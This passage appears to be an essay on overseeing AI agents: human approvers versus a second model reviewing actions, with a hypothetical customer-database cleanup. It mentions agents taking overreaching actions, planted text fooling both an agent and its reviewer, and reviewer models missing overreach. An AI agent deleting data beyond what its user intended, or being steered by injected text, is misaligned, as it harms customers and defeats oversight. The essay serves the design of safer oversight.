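Since approvers miss so much, a company could have a second AI model approve routine actions instead. Yan's results give this idea some support. If the system had blocked whatever the model flagged, instead of asking people about it, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions. It would also have blocked three of the 11 necessary actions (about 27%), whereas people who reviewed everything refused about 6% of those. The test had only 18 scripted actions, so these rates for the model are imprecise. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task, but a blocked booking is usually easier to fix than a leaked bank statement.

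*Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues for keeping people involved. A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague for a model to judge each action against. Some of what matters is only in the user's head, and no model, however capable, can recover it. An attacker who can fool the agent with planted text may be able to fool the reviewing model in the same way. A rule that a person writes directly, such as permission to read only one folder, requires no guessing about what she meant. The paper also reports that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products it examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

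That last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made automated review the default in Claude Code. The argument about what the user knows is better, but it assumes that people use that knowledge. Yan's participants knew which tasks they had assigned and still approved much of what fell outside them. The argument about attackers seems to me the hardest to answer with a better model alone, since the agent and the model reviewing it read the same poisoned text.

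Nadella encourages companies to have models test and verify each other, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes," in which one opaque model checks another. Automated reviewers also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Yan cites a test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

Automated review also changes the person's job from deciding on single actions to setting the rules and handling the exceptions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewing model gains real authority over ordinary actions, and she can keep real authority over the policy only if she finds out what the model lets through. She could read a random sample of approved actions every week to see some of what it lets through. She could also plant harmless actions that the model should reject and measure how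 often it approves them.

Writing rules is difficult too. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask," which postponed the decision. Having a model draft the rules helps only in part. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites a system whose automatically written rules covered about 71% of the constraints a task needed.

A company that adopts automated review should not also keep a person clicking "allow" to take the blame. In *Don't blame me*, people chose more accurately only when the software left them a single option, and those people also felt less responsible for a crash. The software was designed to be perfectly accurate until the last round, so their consent did not improve safety.

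### Cleaning up a company's customer records

A hypothetical company with 40,000 customer records asks an agent to merge duplicates and remove inactive customers before a move to new software. The agent counts anyone without an order in two years as inactive, which covers 4,800 people. But 640 of them pay for annual maintenance contracts. Another system handles their bills, so they never place an order.

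| Condition | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | The agent deletes live records as soon as the approver answers | The agent works on a copy, and the company can restore archived records for 30 days |
| Sight of the system's state | The prompt shows a database command | Separate software lists who would disappear and checks them against the bills |
| Retained skill | The approver is a marketing assistant | The approver manages customer accounts and knows about the contracts |
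| Spare attention | She answers 60 prompts in an afternoon | She reviews one plan, and sees a prompt only if the agent departs from it |
| Backing from the organization | The move is due that evening | Her manager has agreed that it can slip by two days |
| Freedom from punishment | A weekly report ranks staff by tasks completed | Refusals stay out of her appraisal |
| Taking effect | She can send the agent a message telling it to stop | A button withdraws the agent's access to the database |

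In the weak arrangement, the harmful command comes up at the 41st prompt. It is a single correct line that deletes every customer whose last order is too old, and the assistant approves it. She has the right to refuse, but the screen doesn't show that some of these customers have maintenance contracts. She can also stop the agent, but it has already finished by the time customers start to complain. The last backup is a week old, so restoring it would lose a week of orders.

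In the strong arrangement, the account manager sees that 640 of the "inactive" customers have paid a bill in the past year. She approves the merge but refuses the removal. Her refusal covers the result, so the software also blocks any other command that would remove those customers. The agent asks what should count as inactive, and she tells it to count payments as activity.

Suppose nobody had thought to check the bills, and the company had archived all 4,800 records. If each maintenance customer contacts the company about once a year, around 53 of the 640 would contact it within the 30 days. That is enough for someone to spot the pattern and restore the rest.

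The same 30 days give little protection against an isolated mistake. If the agent has merged the records of two different people called Maria Santos, and each contacts the company once a year, there is only about a 16% chance that either will do so before the old records disappear. Someone has to look for such errors. If 2% of the merges are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the errors.

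The strong arrangement might take two extra days and several hours of the account manager's time. That would be excessive for a list of newsletter subscribers that the company could rebuild in an afternoon. In that case, the company could keep a copy of the old list and let the agent work without approval.
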